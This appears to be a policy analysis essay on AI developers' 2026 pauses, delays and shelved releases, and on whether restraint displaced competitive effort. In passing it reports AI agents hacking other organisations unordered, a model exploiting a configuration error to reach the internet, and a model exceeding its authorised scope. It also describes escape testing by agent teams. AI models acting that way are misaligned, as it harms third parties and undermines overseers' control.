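| August | Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and some higher-risk training for several weeks | The release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September | OpenAI restarted its largest run |
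| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | Its plan to build an automated AI researcher | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The release of GPT-6.1 Sol | Google released further Gemini 4 models in October and November |
| November to at least January | Anthropic delayed initial training of its next model and held back new frontier releases | Smaller internal research and sales of current models | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber |

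The August pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's own AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. These attacks were failures of control rather than escalation by the developers, because nobody at either company had ordered them. Both companies had strong reasons to stop and fix the cause, even if they had no interest in slowing the race.

OpenAI paused some of its training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. It restarted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training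 after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI said in its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the pause had hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other developers kept comparable standards.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to restraint in the ordinary sense, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But a shelved model can still be useful inside the company. OpenAI resumed internal use of its "frontier models" on 1 October, a phrase that may or may not include GPT-6.1 Astra. If unreleased models do more of the work of building their successors, limiting releases could leave the race almost unchanged.

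### The letter, the essay and the accord

In late summer, many AI researchers, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking governments to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. The signatories had not yet placed any limits on AI.

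In a related criticism of the August pauses, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on risks can keep up. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. OpenAI soon made a similar promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi credits both companies with letting evaluators in but finds that neither has given them the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property. This is a commercial version of the inspection problem that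 Coe and Vaynman describe.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, check its own controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

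The accord is a poor place to look for displacement because it doesn't cap capability, computing power or the pace of training. A company could carry out every part of it and still train its next model on schedule. It resembles Responsible Care more than SALT, and the danger is that companies will sign it to improve their reputations. Outside auditors should reduce this danger, but each company can choose its own auditor.

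### Anthropic's delay

The most substantial restraint so far is the delay Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's September pause.

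*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is about half of that gap, and OpenAI's 11 days are about an eighth. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes that this will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News.

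Outsiders also cannot verify the original schedule. Anthropic announced the delay in late November and had not previously published a start date. Large training runs often slip for ordinary reasons such as late chips or unfinished data. The transfer of staff and the hold on new releases make a deliberate delay more believable, but neither proves that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November.

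Anthropic also now bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to develop future models for 14 days, except in safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the essay. Amodei wants a law that would extend this period to between 60 and 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments and does not commit to them permanently.

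### Did the effort go elsewhere?

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at almost the same time as it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the timing is weak evidence that a company blocked from selling one model will push another. A model takes months to train and test, so Sol must have been well advanced before OpenAI decided to shelve Astra. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had moved Sol's release forward or loosened its tests to fill the gap, but nothing made public shows that it did either.

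GPT-6 Cyber is a similar case. According to a headline on the Chinese news site that published Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI launched it on 6 November and rated it "critical", the top level of cyber risk. The launch came five weeks after the training pause ended, but OpenAI had already said when it launched GPT-6 Astra in early September that it planned to offer some customers a version with looser cyber safeguards. Releasing a strong hacking tool could do harm whatever the reason, but because the plan came before the September pause, the release is weak evidence of displacement.

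Google seems to have kept moving fast while Anthropic and OpenAI held back. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The series was probably already under way when Anthropic announced its delay, because Google had introduced Gemini 4 Argon two months earlier, on 30 September. Google could still have been exploiting the pause, which would be ordinary competition in the core domain.

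Small numbers of releases can't settle the matter in any case. Suppose a company releases an average of two major models per quarter, at irregular intervals. By chance alone, it would release four or more in about one out of every seven quarters. Pauses also bunch releases together, since work delayed by a two-week pause tends to finish soon after it ends.

The evidence on computing power is thinner. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity. Altman was discussing a joint pause with his staff the same week. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing its training, because it can use the same chips to serve paying customers. That would be displacement in the strict sense, and mostly harmless.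 OpenAI used some of the September pause for security tests, but it has not published a breakdown of how it used the idle capacity.

The pauses do not appear to have affected purchases of new computing power. Developers and cloud companies order chips and sites far in advance. In July, before OpenAI or Anthropic had announced a pause, SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had again raised its spending plan for 2026. Amodei prefers legal limits on capability to limits on computing power, so his proposals would let the stock of chips keep growing. In Gan's model of a pause between states, that growth makes a later breakout faster.

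The pauses have also displaced staff into safety and security work, as they were meant to and as critics of the companies wanted. Dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic also says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and put engineers to work on security.

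AI developers can also use restraint to compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi suspects that some recruits just tell Anthropic what it would like to hear. It is hard to think of an equivalent among states, since building too many missiles did not cause the Soviet Union to lose its missile designers to the United States.

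Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay either. The company had raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market flotation in history, and its shares rose 16% on the day of the essay. A broker recommended the shares and the index company MSCI added them to an index the same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, argues that slowing down suits the developers, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors can more easily see a route to profit without an endless race. If he is right, some of this restraint costs the companies less than it appears to, and they have less reason to make up for it in other areas.

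### Lobbying and the quarrel over Cursor

Companies that slow down might put more effort into shaping the rules for everyone. On 9 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported the company's appeal for help in slowing the race. In October a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of its main lobbyists promised to revise the text, including on whether federal rules should override state laws.

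Critics see an attempt to shut out competitors. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is happening openly. Amodei says his proposed rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the threshold to a regulator, so smaller developers can't yet tell whether the rules would cover them.

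The pauses probably did not cause lobbying that favours large companies, though such lobbying could do real harm. In a policy essay that was online by June, Amodei argued that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had exposed serious cyber risks and made AI a matter of national strategic importance, and Sacks's complaint is even older. The summer's incidents are a likely cause of both the pauses and the lobbying, since they gave the two companies a reason to pause and a stronger argument for regulation.

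The clearest hostile act between developers in this period was OpenAI's move against Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, had bought the company that makes Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. OpenAI also restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

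A dispute over access is the kind of peripheral conflict to expect between companies, because it hurts a rival without involving the restrained activity. Programmers who relied on OpenAI's models inside Cursor would suffer much of the harm. But the purchase by SpaceX is enough to explain the decision, since few companies want to supply a competitor that can learn from their product. Anthropic restricted the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, when no training pause was in force and OpenAI was reported to be buying Windsurf.

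### The next gap, and the missing data

Ten months and a handful of short restraints are too little evidence to show a pattern. Each possible sign of displacement has a simpler explanation that fits at least as well, and the clearest shift in effort was toward security and safety.

Tighter limits could produce more displacement, depending on how they are defined. On 30 November OpenAI proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The cap would rise as safety methods improve. Its thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and partly on other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from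 techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

A developer close to a perplexity cap would therefore have a good reason to work on reasoning instead. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift towards an unmeasured task. Anthropic's delay has a similar but milder gap, because it applies to pretraining and the company could still do more reinforcement learning on existing models. However, some of the staff moving to safety work come from reinforcement learning.

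The most useful missing data are monthly figures on how each developer divides its computing power among pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use, safety research and customers. If a pause in pretraining shifted effort to other work, the other shares should rise by more than they did in earlier gaps between training runs. Total use also matters, because idle chips would mean the company had given up some use of its computing power.

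Researchers would also need to know what each company had planned. Every quarter, a developer could give its planned release dates, training schedule and hiring targets to an outside auditor, who could later compare them with what happened. This would have shown whether GPT-6.1 Sol came out early and whether Anthropic had meant to start in November. Evaluators with employee-like access could collect both kinds of data, if the companies let them publish totals that reveal no trade secrets.

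Some of the evidence will become public anyway. American law requires quarterly lobbying reports, and Anthropic, as a listed company, must now publish regular accounts that should show its spending on computing power. The figures OpenAI has released on its models' progress are less useful because they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

As with Responsible Care, researchers would also have to compare companies under a restraint with those outside it. Google, Meta and xAI could serve as the comparison group while OpenAI and Anthropic hold back, but only if all five report the same things. Because there are so few developers and each watches the others, researchers would probably need several years of these reports to tell displacement from an ordinary product cycle.
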